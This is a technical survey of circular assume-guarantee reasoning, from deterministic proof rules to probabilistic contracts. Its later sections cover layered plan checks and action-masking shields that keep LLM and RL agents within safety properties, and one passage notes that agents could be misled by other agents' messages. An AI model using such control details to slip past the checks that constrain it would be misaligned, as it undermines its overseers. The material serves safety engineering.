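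In the counterexample to McMillan's rule, two programs juggle four tokens. Each program has a left hand and a right hand, and each hand is a variable that is true while it holds a token. M₁ controls l₁ and r₁, and M₂ controls l₂ and r₂. At every step, each program passes whatever is in its left hand to its right hand, and its left hand catches whatever was in the other program's right hand:

| Program | Variable | Takes the old value of |
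|---|---|---|
| M₁ | l₁ | r₂ |
| M₁ | r₁ | l₁ |
| M₂ | l₂ | r₁ |
| M₂ | r₂ | l₂ |

All four variables start true. Each then copies a true value at every step, so all four stay true forever.

Suppose an engineer wants to prove only that both left hands always hold a token. In C1, Namjoshi and Trefler's version of McMillan's rule, the proof of each claim may assume the other claims in the goal at earlier steps. The claims here are "l₁ is true" and "l₂ is true". One of them must come first in the fixed order, and its proof can't assume the other at the same step. If l₁ comes first, the engineer must show from M₁ alone that l₁ is true at each step whenever l₁ and l₂ were true at all earlier steps.

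This premise is false. The new value of l₁ is the old value of r₂, and neither claim concerns r₂. M₁ doesn't control r₂, so it allows a history in which r₂ is false from the start, l₁ and l₂ are both true at step 0, and l₁ is false at step 1. M₂ would never produce such a history, but the rule requires each proof to leave out at least one component, so a proof about M₁ can't use the code of M₂. If l₂ comes first instead, the proof fails in the same way.

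The engineer could succeed by proving a stronger property. If the goal becomes that all four hands always hold a token, each claim follows from another claim one step earlier, and C1 applies easily. Namjoshi and Trefler compare this to ordinary induction, where one often has to prove a stronger statement than the one wanted because the original is too weak to prove the next step. C1 does not provide a way to add such claims.

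### A liveness goal that safety can't support

Abadi and Lamport's rule lets the engineer choose extra assertions, namely the components' assumptions. It is incomplete because those assumptions have to follow from safety properties.

In Namjoshi and Trefler's example, one process repeatedly copies *y* into *x*. The other repeatedly sets *y* to true, and may set it back to false only while *x* is true. The goal is that *x* and *y* are each true infinitely often. This holds because *y* keeps becoming true and then stays true until the first process has copied it.

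To use the Decomposition Theorem, the engineer must derive the first process's assumption from the closures of the two goals. Both goals are pure liveness properties, so their closures are "true", and the only assumption that follows from "true" is "true" itself. The first process would therefore have to make *x* true infinitely often in every environment, even one where *y* is always false, which it can't do.

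The second process makes *y* true regardless of *x*, so this example is not circular and the ordinary one-way chain would prove the goal. Lamport's 2025 version of the theorem would also cover it.

### A rule with room for extra assertions

Namjoshi and Trefler's own rule, C3, adds two auxiliary assertions, h₁ and h₂, which don't appear in the conclusion:

> ⟨H⟩ M₁ ⟨(h₂ and g₂) ▷ (h₁ and (g₁ if h₂))⟩
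> ⟨H⟩ M₂ ⟨(h₁ and g₁) ▷ (h₂ and (g₂ if h₁))⟩
> therefore ⟨H⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨always (g₁ and g₂)⟩

H and ▷ have the same meanings as in McMillan's rule.

The soundness proof again uses induction. Suppose g₁, g₂, h₁ and h₂ all held at every step before *i*. The two premises then give h₁ and h₂ at step *i*. Since h₂ holds, the first premise gives g₁, and since h₁ holds, the second gives g₂. The auxiliary assertions depend only on earlier steps, and the goals depend on the auxiliary assertions at the same step, so every cycle of reliance includes a delay.

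For the jugglers, g₁ is "l₁ is true" and g₂ is "l₂ is true", and the engineer can choose "r₁ is true" for h₁ and "r₂ is true" for h₂. M₁ must now keep l₁ and r₁ true on the assumption that r₂ and l₂ have been true so far, and it does. At step 5, for instance, l₁ is true because r₂ was true at step 4, and r₁ is true because l₁ was true at step 4, which was because r₂ was true at step 3. The check for M₂ is the same with the subscripts swapped.

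C3 also handles the liveness example. The engineer chooses "true" for h₁ and "*y* is true infinitely often" for h₂. At step 0 there are no earlier steps to assume anything about, but the proof for the first process can use h₂ at that same step because of the part "g₁ if h₂". This choice works if the first process copies at every step. If it can pause, it might miss every moment when *y* is true, so h₂ must also include the condition that *y*, once true, stays true until *x* is true.

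If h₁ and h₂ are both "true", C3 reduces to a case of C1. Namjoshi and Trefler note that proofs done with C1, including McMillan's proof of Tomasulo's algorithm, work the same way under the new rule.

They prove that C3 is complete for linear temporal logic: whenever the conclusion is true, some choice of h₁ and h₂ makes both premises true. The proof constructs h₁ by taking all the histories that M₁ allows under H and hiding the variables that only M₁ uses. The resulting assertion describes how the shared variables can behave when M₁ is running. The proof constructs h₂ from M₂ in the same way. If H concerns only shared variables, then so do h₁ and h₂. The juggling proof fits this pattern, since r₁ and r₂ are the variables the two programs share.

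Namjoshi and Trefler's completeness theorem shows that suitable assertions exist, but it doesn't show that anyone can find short ones. An exact description of everything a component can do at its interface may be nearly as complicated as the component, and then the proof saves little work. They expect well-designed programs, however, to have narrow interfaces with simple descriptions.

### Why separate checks can't decide every pairing

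This theorem seems to contradict one Maier proved in 2003, that a circular rule can't be both sound and complete if it examines each component separately.

The theorem is about rules with a side condition, like the ban on shared outputs for Moore machines. Maier calls such a rule complete if its side condition is true whenever the premises and the conclusion are all true, so the rule never excludes a case where circular reasoning would have given the right answer. The side condition can combine the answers to any finite number of yes-or-no questions in any way. Each question can be about the properties and either component, but not both components at once.

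An example shows why this isn't enough. Suppose that two components both restrict what a display can show, and that both guarantees are "the display never overflows". As before, each component trivially keeps this promise on the assumption that the promise holds, so the premises are always true. Now consider a family of faulty components. B₁ allows the display to overflow at step 1 but at no other step, B₂ allows it only at step 2, and so on. Since a composition has only the behaviours that both components allow, the results are:

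| | B₁ | B₂ | B₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B₁** | can overflow | never overflows | never overflows |
| **B₂** | never overflows | can overflow | never overflows |
| **B₃** | never overflows | never overflows | can overflow |

A sound and complete rule would have to accept every pair of different components and reject every pair of identical ones. If its side condition depends on ten yes-or-no questions about the first component, the answers can form 1,024 patterns, so among 1,025 faulty components at least two, say B₃ and B₅, produce the same pattern.

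The pairs (B₃, B₅) and (B₅, B₅) have the same second component, and the answers about their first components are the same, so the side condition must accept both pairs or reject both. If it accepts both, the rule is unsound, because two copies of B₅ can overflow. If it rejects both, the rule is incomplete, because B₃ and B₅ together never overflow. With a larger family, the same argument covers more questions and questions with more than two possible answers.

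Maier proves this for circular rules in general, provided that the algebra contains large enough families like this one, as the usual sets of behaviours do. The theorem applies to the rule for Moore machines, whose side condition compares lists of ports, and to McMillan's two-component rule, so neither can cover every case where circular reasoning is safe.

The theorem does not apply to rules that require checking both components together. In the trivial case, the side condition is the conclusion itself, so checking it means proving the conclusion directly. Maier's requirement that the two guarantees not block each other is more useful, but it also concerns histories of the composition. Maier suggests that automatic tools should keep to separate checks and accept some incompleteness, because they cannot handle large compositions. A complete rule might be better for proofs done mostly by hand.

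### Two meanings of "complete"

The two theorems are compatible because they use different definitions. Maier's definition fits an engineer who already knows what each component guarantees under which assumptions and wants to check whether those facts can be combined. Namjoshi and Trefler's definition fits an engineer who starts from the goal and may invent any assertions that help prove it.

Maier shows that if a rule has no auxiliary assertions to invent, completeness in Namjoshi and Trefler's sense implies completeness in Maier's sense. Therefore, any sound circular rule that checks components separately and is complete in Namjoshi and Trefler's sense must use auxiliary assertions, as C3 does.

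The faulty displays show how the assertions help. To prove that B₃ and B₅ together never overflow, let h₁ be "the display is fine now, or this is step 3", and let h₂ be "the display is fine now, or this is step 5". B₃ always satisfies h₁. It also keeps the display fine whenever h₂ holds, because h₂ requires the display to be fine at step 3 and B₃ requires it at every other step. The check for B₅ is similar, so both premises of C3 are true.

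These assertions contain the numbers 3 and 5, and a different pair would need different numbers. The counting argument depends on a fixed, finite list of questions, so it doesn't apply to a rule that allows a new assertion for every pair. Maier describes this as a trade-off in which the components to check become simpler but the search for a proof becomes harder.

### Is the circle necessary?

The one-way chain is also complete in Namjoshi and Trefler's sense, because the intermediate property can be an exact description of the first component. So a chain can prove anything that C3 can. Namjoshi and Trefler also show how to turn a proof of either kind into the other.

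To remove the circle from a proof that uses C3, the engineer uses everything the first premise requires of M₁, together with H, as the intermediate property. For the copying processes, where *c* and *d* should always be 0, this property is "*c* is 0 at each step if *d* was 0 at all earlier steps". The process that controls *c* satisfies it without any assumption about its environment. The process that controls *d* then has to satisfy "*c* and *d* are always 0" assuming the intermediate property holds, which it does. The proof is no longer circular because only the second process relies on the other.

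The drawback is a more complicated intermediate property. The engineer must think of a conditional promise that relates *c* and *d* over time, whereas the circular proof needed only two simple facts, "*c* is 0" and "*d* is 0". The second check must also establish both goals at once, by alternating between *c* and *d* one step at a time. Abd Elkader (2016) points out in *Automated Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* that translated proofs still contain the operator ▷, so they still need the induction.

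Translating in the other direction, from a chain proof to a circular one, adds nothing useful. The chain's intermediate property becomes h₁, in the form "this property held now or at some earlier step", and the goal becomes g₂ in the same form. Both h₂ and g₁ are "true". The result is written as a circular proof, but M₁ relies on nothing from M₂.

Namjoshi and Trefler conclude that circularity is a rather weak notion in this logic, and they are right about what can be proved. Rushby complained that intermediate properties hide a dependency that exists in the design. The translation also keeps that dependency, but expresses it within a single formula. The practical argument for circular rules is that people, and perhaps programs, can find two simple assertions more easily than one complicated one.

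### Letting a program search for both assumptions

Researchers had automated the search for assumptions by the early 2000s, but only for one-way rules. Abd Elkader's thesis presents what it describes as the first fully automatic method for a circular one. The rule, CIRC-AG, has three premises:

> M₁ satisfies g₂ ▷ g₁
> M₂ satisfies g₁ ▷ g₂
> g₁ ∥ g₂ satisfies P
> therefore M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies P

Here the components, the assumptions g₁ and g₂, and the goal P are all machines that allow certain finite sequences of actions. The first premise means that if M₁ can perform a sequence, and g₂ allows that sequence without its last action, then g₁ allows the whole sequence. The rule covers only safety properties because the sequences are all finite.

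Abd Elkader's small example has two components, In and Out, which share the actions "send" and "ack". The goal is for the two actions to alternate, starting with "send". Neither component guarantees this by itself, since In can perform two acks in a row and Out two sends. But the other component would have to take part in the repeated action, and it never does, so together they just repeat "in, send, out, ack".

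CIRC-AG is sound and complete in Namjoshi and Trefler's sense. As with the other rules, completeness has an unexciting proof: g₁ and g₂ can be the components themselves, with their private actions hidden. The aim of the algorithm is to find something much smaller. It works in a loop:

1. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, proposes machines g₁ and g₂ that satisfy all the constraints collected so far. It tries to use as few states as possible.
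2. The algorithm checks the three premises. If all are true, it has proved the goal.
3. If a premise is false, the check produces a sequence of actions as a counterexample. If this shows that the two components together can violate the goal, the algorithm has found a real error and stops.
4. Otherwise, it turns the counterexample into a new constraint and returns to the first stage.

The constraints have to link the two assumptions. Suppose the first premise fails because M₁ can perform "send, send", g₂ allows "send", and g₁ doesn't allow "send, send". The algorithm could fix this by removing "send" from g₂ or by adding "send, send" to g₁, but it can't yet determine which is right. So it adds a constraint that requires one or the other, and the solver chooses between them while also satisfying every other constraint.

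The search starts with two states in total and allows another only when no smaller pair satisfies the constraints. Abd Elkader proves that it always terminates and that, if the goal is true, it finds assumptions with the smallest possible total number of states. For In and Out, the search succeeded on the seventh attempt, with two machines of two states each.

Abd Elkader compared the method with an established one that uses a one-way rule and learns its single assumption from counterexamples. The systems included a model of a gas station, a client-server application, the event handling of a user interface called Chiron, and a NASA rover. Each run had a limit of 1,800 seconds:

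| System | Circular: time | Circular: states in g₁ + g₂ | One-way: time | One-way: states in assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas station, 5 customers | 309 s | 3 + 3 | over 1,800 s | over 207 |
| Client-server, 6 clients | 11 s | 7 + 2 | 8 s | 256 |
| Client-server, 9 clients | 250 s | 10 + 2 | 725 s | 2,816 |
| Chiron, 5 event handlers | 34 s | 2 + 2 | 33 s | 122 |
| Rover, 4 users | 1,221 s | 9 + 2 | over 1,800 s | over 1,210 |

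The circular method's assumptions were smaller in every case, and it was usually faster on large systems. On small ones, the two methods took about the same time. In the largest Chiron model, the circular method explored more states than the learning method, even though its assumptions were tiny. Abd Elkader suspects that the circular method was ill-suited to the way the system was divided, which earlier researchers had found best for the learning method.

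The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of circularity, however. Namjoshi and Trefler's translation implies that a small one-way assumption should exist whenever a small circular pair does. For nine clients, you could combine the machines with 10 and 2 states into a single assumption with about 21 states, provided that they use only actions the components share. That is one state for each pair of states, plus one for when the other side has broken its promise and anything is allowed. The learning method ended up with 2,816 states, so much of the difference must come from how it searches. Gupta, McMillan and Fu had already used a SAT solver to look for the smallest one-way assumption, and Abd Elkader's search follows theirs, so comparing those two methods would show more clearly what the circular rule contributes.

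A follow-up, *Automated circular assume-guarantee reasoning with N-way decomposition and alphabet refinement* (2016), extends the search to systems with more than two components. Its method starts with assumptions that mention only a few actions and adds more actions when the proof needs them.

### What hardware engineers do instead

In industry, people still write most assumptions themselves, and they don't always use a sound rule to combine them. In *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice*, Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues described their experience in 2015 of verifying commercial chips. They found McMillan's rule hard to use, partly because keeping many properties in a valid order is a burden. The premises are also awkward to write in SystemVerilog, the standard language for such properties, because the obvious translation of q ▷ p checks the formula at every step instead of only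 at the start.

Engineers therefore often use a simpler method, the unrestricted circular rule. They check each module while assuming the other modules' properties always hold, and conclude that every property holds. Agarwal and colleagues warn that this rule is unsound for liveness and can go wrong in several ways even for safety.

One way is a loop with no delay. Verification tools report such a loop if it is in the circuit, but not if it passes through the properties. Suppose module A should keep a signal *f* on, and module B copies *f* to a signal *g* in the same cycle. The engineer checks A by assuming that B always keeps *g* on and never has *g* on while *f* is off. Together these assumptions imply that *f* is on, so the tool proves A's property whatever A does. It then uses that property to prove B's.

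A subtler error involves a queue with room for eight packets. Module A must not add a packet when the queue is full, and module B must not remove one when it is empty. A four-bit counter counts the packets. Suppose B has a bug and removes a packet from an empty queue. The counter goes from 0 to 15, its largest value, so in the next cycle the queue seems to have overflowed. This violates A's property, which the check of B uses as an assumption. Some tools discard any history that can't continue without violating an assumption. They therefore discard every history that contains B's error, and report that B is correct.

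Abadi and Lamport found this weakness in the plain conditional, and here B's own error even causes the later violation that excuses that error. The engineers fix this by rewriting A's property as "if the counter is 8, A does not add a packet". A broken counter no longer violates that property, so the history can continue and the tool reports the error.

Agarwal and colleagues also found the "eventually 1" failure in a real design. A master module issued requests and a slave module answered them over AXI4, a widely used standard for connections inside chips. Each module kept its replies in a two-place queue and handled them strictly in order. In the failing case, the slave sends the first half of a reply to a read request, then two replies to write requests, then the second half of the read reply. The first half and one write reply fill the master's queue. The master can't clear the first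 half until the second arrives, so it can't accept the other write reply. That write reply is ahead of the second half in the slave's queue, so neither module can proceed.

The master is supposed to eventually accept every write reply, and the slave is supposed to eventually finish every read reply. Both checks passed when the engineers checked each module assuming the other module's property held, but both properties failed when they checked the whole system. They also tried every way of applying McMillan's rule to the two properties, and at least one check failed each time, as it should when the properties don't hold.

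The engineers then replaced "eventually" with deadlines. With the master's deadline at 8 cycles, the results depended on the slave's:

| Slave's deadline | Check of the master | Check of the slave |
|---|---|---|
| 9 cycles or fewer | passes | fails |
| 10 or 11 cycles | fails | fails |
| 12 cycles or more | fails | passes |

Other deadlines for the master gave similar results, and no combination let both modules pass. The deadlines exposed the deadlock even with the simple method. Agarwal and colleagues consider this an advantage for users who don't know about the danger of circular reasoning.

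### Finding invariants one component at a time

Not all of the more recent work on automating proofs uses circular rules. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) uses a one-way chain to find an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start, stays true at every step, and implies the safety property. Such a statement can be very complicated for a large system, so Dardik and Kang look for a smaller one for each component, using what the component may assume. Together, the smaller invariants form an invariant for the whole system.

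Their first case study is two-phase commit, a protocol that lets several databases agree whether to carry out a transaction. Messages go both ways between the databases and a coordinator, but the proof goes only from the coordinator, through the network, to the databases. The coordinator guarantees that it orders a commit only after every database has reported that it is ready, and that it never orders both a commit and an abort. The network's guarantee restates this for the messages that arrive, and the proof uses that to show that the databases never disagree.

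An existing tool took 34.8 seconds to find an invariant for the whole protocol. For the three components it took 15.4, 30.4 and 6.1 seconds. Running these three searches in parallel would take 30.4 seconds, slightly less than the search for the whole protocol, but running them one after another would take 51.9 seconds.

The benefit was larger in the second case study, a protocol that MongoDB uses to keep copies of a database consistent. The tool failed to find invariants for the whole protocol and for two of its three components, so Dardik and Kang wrote those themselves. The computer-checked proof for the whole protocol needed 1,686 steps, while the proofs for the three components needed 61, 123 and 188. Dividing the protocol also showed which components rely on which. For example, the component that runs elections guarantees at most one leader per term, and the component that maintains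 the log assumes this.

Dardik and Kang chose the components and wrote all the connecting assumptions by hand. They describe finding those assumptions automatically as a substantial research problem of its own. They also leave open whether their rules are complete, and plan to add circular rules later.

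## What happens when each guarantee holds only with some probability?

The rules so far require that a component never breaches its guarantee while its assumption holds. Real parts fail occasionally, and a component that contains a language model can produce different outputs from the same input. To allow for this, we could attach a probability to each guarantee, so that a component keeps its guarantee in, say, 99% of the runs in which its partner keeps its own. But if the components rely on each other, we can conclude almost nothing about the system from these figures.

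### Perfect conditional reliability, 10% success

In the example of the copying processes, the guarantees are "*c* is always 0" and "*d* is always 0". Suppose a faulty power supply sets both variables to 0 at the start of 10% of runs and to 1 at the start of the other 90%. The processes then copy each other's value forever, so both guarantees hold in 10% of runs and fail in the rest.

Whenever *d* stays at 0, so does *c*. Each process therefore succeeds with probability 1 given that the other does, yet they succeed together only 10% of the time. We could replace 10% with one in a million, and both conditional probabilities would still be 1.

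As with the unrestricted circular rule, nothing here limits the share of runs in which both guarantees fail. To find the probability that both succeed, we need at least one unconditional probability. The second process succeeds in 10% of runs, and the first always succeeds when the second does, so the probability that both succeed is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

### Counting one step at a time

Abadi and Lamport's argument about the first breach suggests a better condition. Suppose a system has *n* components and, after every history without a breach, each component breaches its guarantee at the next step with probability at most ε. This includes the empty history, so the condition also covers the first state.

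If there has been no breach before step *t*, the probability that at least one component breaches at step *t* is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, which is at most *n*ε. The system therefore gets through the step with probability at least 1 − *n*ε. Multiplying over *T* steps gives:

> probability of no breach in *T* steps ≥ (1 − *n*ε)^T

If ε is 0, no breach ever happens, as in the original rule. For larger values, the bound shrinks quickly:

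| Components | ε | Steps | Probability of no breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00005 | 100 | at least 99% |
| 2 | 0.001 | 100 | at least 82% (approximately) |
| 5 | 0.01 | 50 | at least 8% (approximately) |

The faulty power supply doesn't meet the condition for any small ε, because each guarantee fails in the very first state with probability 0.9.

### Correlated failures and averaged error rates

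The bound holds whether or not the components fail independently. Within each step, it adds their probabilities of a breach, and the sum is an upper limit on the probability that any of them breaches, however the failures are related. Correlation can therefore make the bound too pessimistic but never too optimistic. If two components each breach with probability 0.001 but always do so together, the system gets through 100 steps with probability 90%, better than the 82% in the table. The probability is 82% if they never breach at the same step.

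Failures can also be correlated over time. An early event, such as a confusing instruction that both components read, might make both unreliable later. The condition already allows for this, because ε must be large enough to bound the probability of failure even in histories that contain the event.

An average error rate cannot be used as ε. Suppose a component handles every request correctly except for one rare kind, on which it always breaches its guarantee. If that request appears in one test step out of a thousand, testers will measure an error rate of 0.001. For two such components, putting that rate into the formula gives a success probability of at least 82% over 100 steps. But if the real partner sends the rare request at the start of every run, the system never succeeds. The true ε is 1, because after some breach-free history the component is certain to fail.

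Testers could safely use an average if they ran the complete system and measured, at each step, how often a breach occurs among the runs that have had none so far. But with the complete system running, they could simply count the runs without a breach. The result also wouldn't show how the system would behave with a different partner, so they would lose the main advantage of checking components separately.

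Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, show that an average success rate can mislead, using a system in which a single coin toss decides whether it succeeds at all its tasks or fails at all of them. Its average success rate on each task is 50%, but after one success the next is certain. They apply a statistical test whose chance of wrongly certifying a success rate above 50% should be at most 5%. For this system the chance is 50%, because the 5% limit holds only if the success rate is at most 50% after every possible history of earlier tasks.

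### Contracts with random inputs

Carmakers and aircraft manufacturers buy many of their parts from suppliers, and may not discover that the whole is unreliable until they assemble it. To address this, *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) extends contracts to cover reliability. Each contract marks some of a component's inputs as random and specifies how likely each history of those inputs is, while the other inputs can take any values. A manufacturer could give a supplier such a contract and ask for a part that satisfies it in 90% of runs.

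A component satisfies a contract "with level β" if, with probability at least β, the random inputs take values for which the component keeps its guarantee whenever its assumption holds, whatever the other inputs are. If two components satisfy their contracts with levels β₁ and β₂, their composition satisfies the combined contract with level β₁ × β₂, so two components at 90% give 81%.

The multiplication is valid because the theory allows two contracts to be combined only if they have different random inputs and neither component controls any of those inputs. The combined contract treats the two sets of inputs as independent. If the first set suits the first component and the second set suits the second, both components satisfy their contracts.

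However, this doesn't remove a circular assumption. If each component assumes the other's guarantee, then by Delahaye and Caillaud's definitions the combined contract guarantees that G₁ and G₂ are either both true or both false, assuming at least one of them is true. Somebody would still have to prove that assumption, and the faulty power supply shows that it can be false in most runs.

*Probabilistic contracts* (Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay, 2011) develops the theory to cover availability as well as reliability, and shows that existing verification methods can check whether a component satisfies such a contract.

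Randomness can also come from inside a component. In *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues consider a controller that should warn a device before shutting it down, but omits the warning 20% of the time. Without a warning, the device shuts down incorrectly 10% of the time. If we assume the warning comes first with probability at least 0.8, the device shuts down correctly with probability at least 0.98, since the probability of an incorrect shutdown is at most 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

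They also have a rule that they call circular. Writing "A ≥ p" for "the safety property A holds with probability at least *p*", it is:

> ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A₂ ≥ p₂⟩
> ⟨A₂ ≥ p₂⟩ M₁ ⟨A₁ ≥ p₁⟩
> ⟨A₁ ≥ p₁⟩ M₂ ⟨G ≥ p⟩
> therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨G ≥ p⟩

M₂ must first guarantee A₂ without relying on anything. M₁ then relies on M₂, and M₂ relies on M₁, so the rule is a one-way chain in which M₂ appears twice. The first premise supplies the unconditional probability that was missing from the power supply example. Each premise must also hold for every way of resolving the choices that the model leaves open, such as which component acts next, and not just on average over typical choices.

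Kwiatkowska and colleagues applied the rule to a protocol that lets a new device choose an unused network address. When the device sent eight probes before using an address, verification with the rule took 108 seconds, compared with 592 for checking the whole system. It showed that the probability of an error was at most nine in a million. The exact probability was about one in a billion, so the bound was valid but very loose.

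*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) also avoids overlaps between contracts. It sets a minimum probability for each event in a contract and combines two contracts only if they share no events. This restriction resembles the ban on shared outputs for Moore machines.

### Three layers in a fixed order

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose probabilistic contracts for agents that use a language model to plan and act. Their example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver tells it to visit three rooms before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods. The language model writes a plan, which then has to pass through three layers:

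- The user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules. It rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours, for example.
- The operational layer checks whether the robot is allowed to act in the world as it currently is. It blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor.
- The functional layer controls the robot's movements. It stops the robot if someone steps into the corridor, and limits the force of its arm.

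Each layer's guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption. Bensalem and colleagues argue that three separate layers are necessary because the information needed for each check becomes available at a different time. For example, nobody can tell from the caregiver's instructions alone whether a room will be closed or where a resident will be standing.

Let p_U, p_O and p_F be the probabilities that the three layers keep their guarantees. The simplest bound on the probability that all three do so is the Fréchet–Bonferroni bound:

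> probability that all three hold ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

The bound holds however the failures are related. If each of the three layers succeeds 99% of the time, the whole succeeds at least 97% of the time. But if each succeeds only two-thirds of the time, the bound is 0. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the equivalent bound for four components is already 0 when each succeeds 75% of the time.

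The chain rule of probability gives an exact figure, but requires more information:

> probability that all three hold = p_U × p_(O given U) × p_(F given U and O)

The second factor is the probability that the operational layer succeeds given that the user layer has, and the third is the probability that the functional layer succeeds given that the other two have. Suppose the three layers fail together in 10% of runs and never fail otherwise. The chain rule correctly gives 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 90%, while the Fréchet–Bonferroni bound gives only 70%.

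Bensalem and colleagues also give an intermediate bound, which adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together. In this example the bound is 100%, which is too high. The formula is an upper bound, although the paper presents it as a lower one, because it leaves out a correction for all three layers failing together.

The chain rule avoids circularity because the user layer's probability has no condition, and each later layer's probability is conditioned only on layers that have already done their checks. If the robot gets stuck, the lower layers report the problem back to the user layer, which produces a new plan, but that plan comes later and passes through all the layers again. The formulas have no term for repeated attempts, so a bound for a robot that replans ten times would also need the probability of success on each attempt given what happened on the earlier ones.

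These probabilities are hard to estimate. Each step of a language-model agent depends on the steps before it, so the usual statistical methods for independent samples don't apply directly. If the developer updates the model, someone has to estimate the probabilities again.

The architecture covers only one agent. Its user layer checks that a plan has a human's authority, but it doesn't check messages from other agents. Those messages could mislead the agent without containing an openly harmful instruction. Bensalem and colleagues suggest another layer that would trace each instruction back to a verified person. They leave open how to design it and how the bound would account for correlated failures between agents. Tracing instructions would establish who authorised a request, but two agents that need each other's guarantees would still need an order of reliance or a per-step condition.

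### Agent Behavioral Contracts

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines contracts that allow language-model agents occasional lapses. A contract contains preconditions on the agent's starting state and two kinds of constraint on what it does afterwards. A single violation of a hard constraint, such as never revealing personal information, is a breach. The agent can briefly violate a soft constraint, such as keeping a professional tone, as long as it recovers.

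The definition has three parameters, *p*, δ and *k*. Provided that the preconditions hold, an agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies its contract over a session if

- with probability at least *p*, every hard constraint holds at every step; and
- with probability at least *p*, whenever the share of violated soft constraints rises above δ, it falls back to δ or less within *k* steps.

For example, if δ is 0.1 and *k* is 3, more than a tenth of the soft constraints may fail at once, but only if the agent corrects this within three steps. Because of this deadline, even a failure to recover happens at a definite step.

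Bhardwaj calculates how much recovery can help. An agent that complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps, gets through 100 steps without a violation only 37% of the time. If it recovers from 95% of violations, the probability that it recovers from all of them is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%. But this counts a run as a success even if a soft constraint failed for several steps, so another agent can rely on the 95% figure only if it can tolerate those lapses.

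Bhardwaj's composition result covers one agent handing its work to another. It requires that the first agent's output, together with a condition on the handoff, satisfies the second agent's preconditions. The two agents' rules about permitted actions must also be consistent, and a recovery by the first agent must leave the second's preconditions true. If these conditions hold, the probability that both agents and the handoff succeed is at least the product of their separate probabilities. With 95% for each agent and 99% for the handoff, this lower bound is about 89%.

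This result doesn't permit mutual reliance. Preconditions describe only the starting state, so a contract can't include an assumption about what another agent does during the session. The 2026 sequel makes the restriction explicit by requiring that the handoffs between agents form no cycle. If a writer and a reviewer pass drafts back and forth, one could treat each turn as a separate agent, so that each turn relies only on earlier ones. But every turn then adds another factor to the product, so ten turns at 95% each give about 60%, even with perfect handoffs.

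Unlike the per-step bound, the product also requires that the second agent's chance of success, given a proper handoff, be independent of whether the first kept its contract. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this and found it false for two agents running on the same model; the agents tended to fail on the same tasks.

The danger of treating correlated failures as independent depends on the second agent's role. Suppose each of two agents succeeds 90% of the time and they always fail together. If the system needs both to succeed, multiplying their success rates gives 81%, which is a safe underestimate of the true 90%. If the second agent is a backup for the first, multiplying their failure rates gives a 1% chance that both fail, but the true chance is 10%.

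Bhardwaj and colleagues instead measure how often groups of agents succeed on the same task, and calculate the lowest overall success rate consistent with those measurements. In a test with four stages, data on single agents and pairs gave a lower bound of about 25%, and adding data on groups of three raised it to 41%. The bound holds regardless of how failures are related, but only for the mix of tasks, the models and the arrangement of agents in the test, so it doesn't provide an ε that holds after every history.

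### After the first breach

All these methods bound the probability that the guarantees hold. For two components with an ε of 0.001, up to 18% of 100-step runs may include a breach. The bound doesn't limit what happens in those runs, and it counts a run with one harmless breach the same as a run that ends in disaster. Once one component has broken its guarantee, the other's contract allows it to do anything.

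A brief fault can also have permanent effects. Suppose both copying processes copy at every step, and a glitch sets *c* to 1 at step 5. At step 6, *c* returns to 0 because it copies *d*, but *d* copies the 1. At step 7, the 1 is back in *c*. It passes between them forever, even though both processes have worked correctly since step 6.

Bensalem and colleagues propose "robust" contracts, under which a small violation of an assumption could weaken the guarantee only proportionately. This requires a way to measure how far a behaviour is from an acceptable one. Such measures exist for physical quantities like speed, but not yet for the meaning of a language model's plan.

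A simpler approach is to give a component a second guarantee that needs a weaker assumption. The two-digit display could guarantee that it shows "error" whenever it receives a number outside 0 to 99. This guarantee doesn't depend on the sender, so it still holds after the sender violates its own.

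## Can learned agents be forced to keep mutual guarantees?

An engineer can examine a program's code to prove that the program keeps its guarantee. This rarely works for an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, because nobody wrote the rules that determine its choices. But if something else blocks every action that would break the guarantee, the engineer doesn't need to predict what the agent will do.

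A shield is a filter on the actions available to a learned agent. At each step, a typical shield gives the agent a list, called a mask, of the actions that can't lead to a violation of some safety property, and the agent chooses from it. Other shields let the agent choose first and replace the choice if it is unsafe. In both cases the safety proof is about the shield and a model of the environment, so it holds even at the start of training, when the agent acts almost at random.

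Shields of this kind enforce only safety properties. They can stop a robot from entering a room but can't make it finish a delivery, so designers depend on the reward for that.

### An action that is safe only if the other agent cooperates

When several agents act at once, the safety of one agent's action may depend on what the others do in the same step. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a minimal example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only one combination is unsafe:

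| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses 0** | safe | safe |
| **Agent 1 chooses 1** | safe, highest reward | unsafe |

A central shield with access to both choices could block the unsafe pair and allow the other three. Now suppose there is no central controller and each agent has its own mask. If agent 1's mask is built without assumptions about agent 2, it must exclude action 1, because agent 2 might also choose 1. Agent 2's mask must exclude action 1 for the same reason. Only the pair (0, 0) is left, and the team loses its best action.

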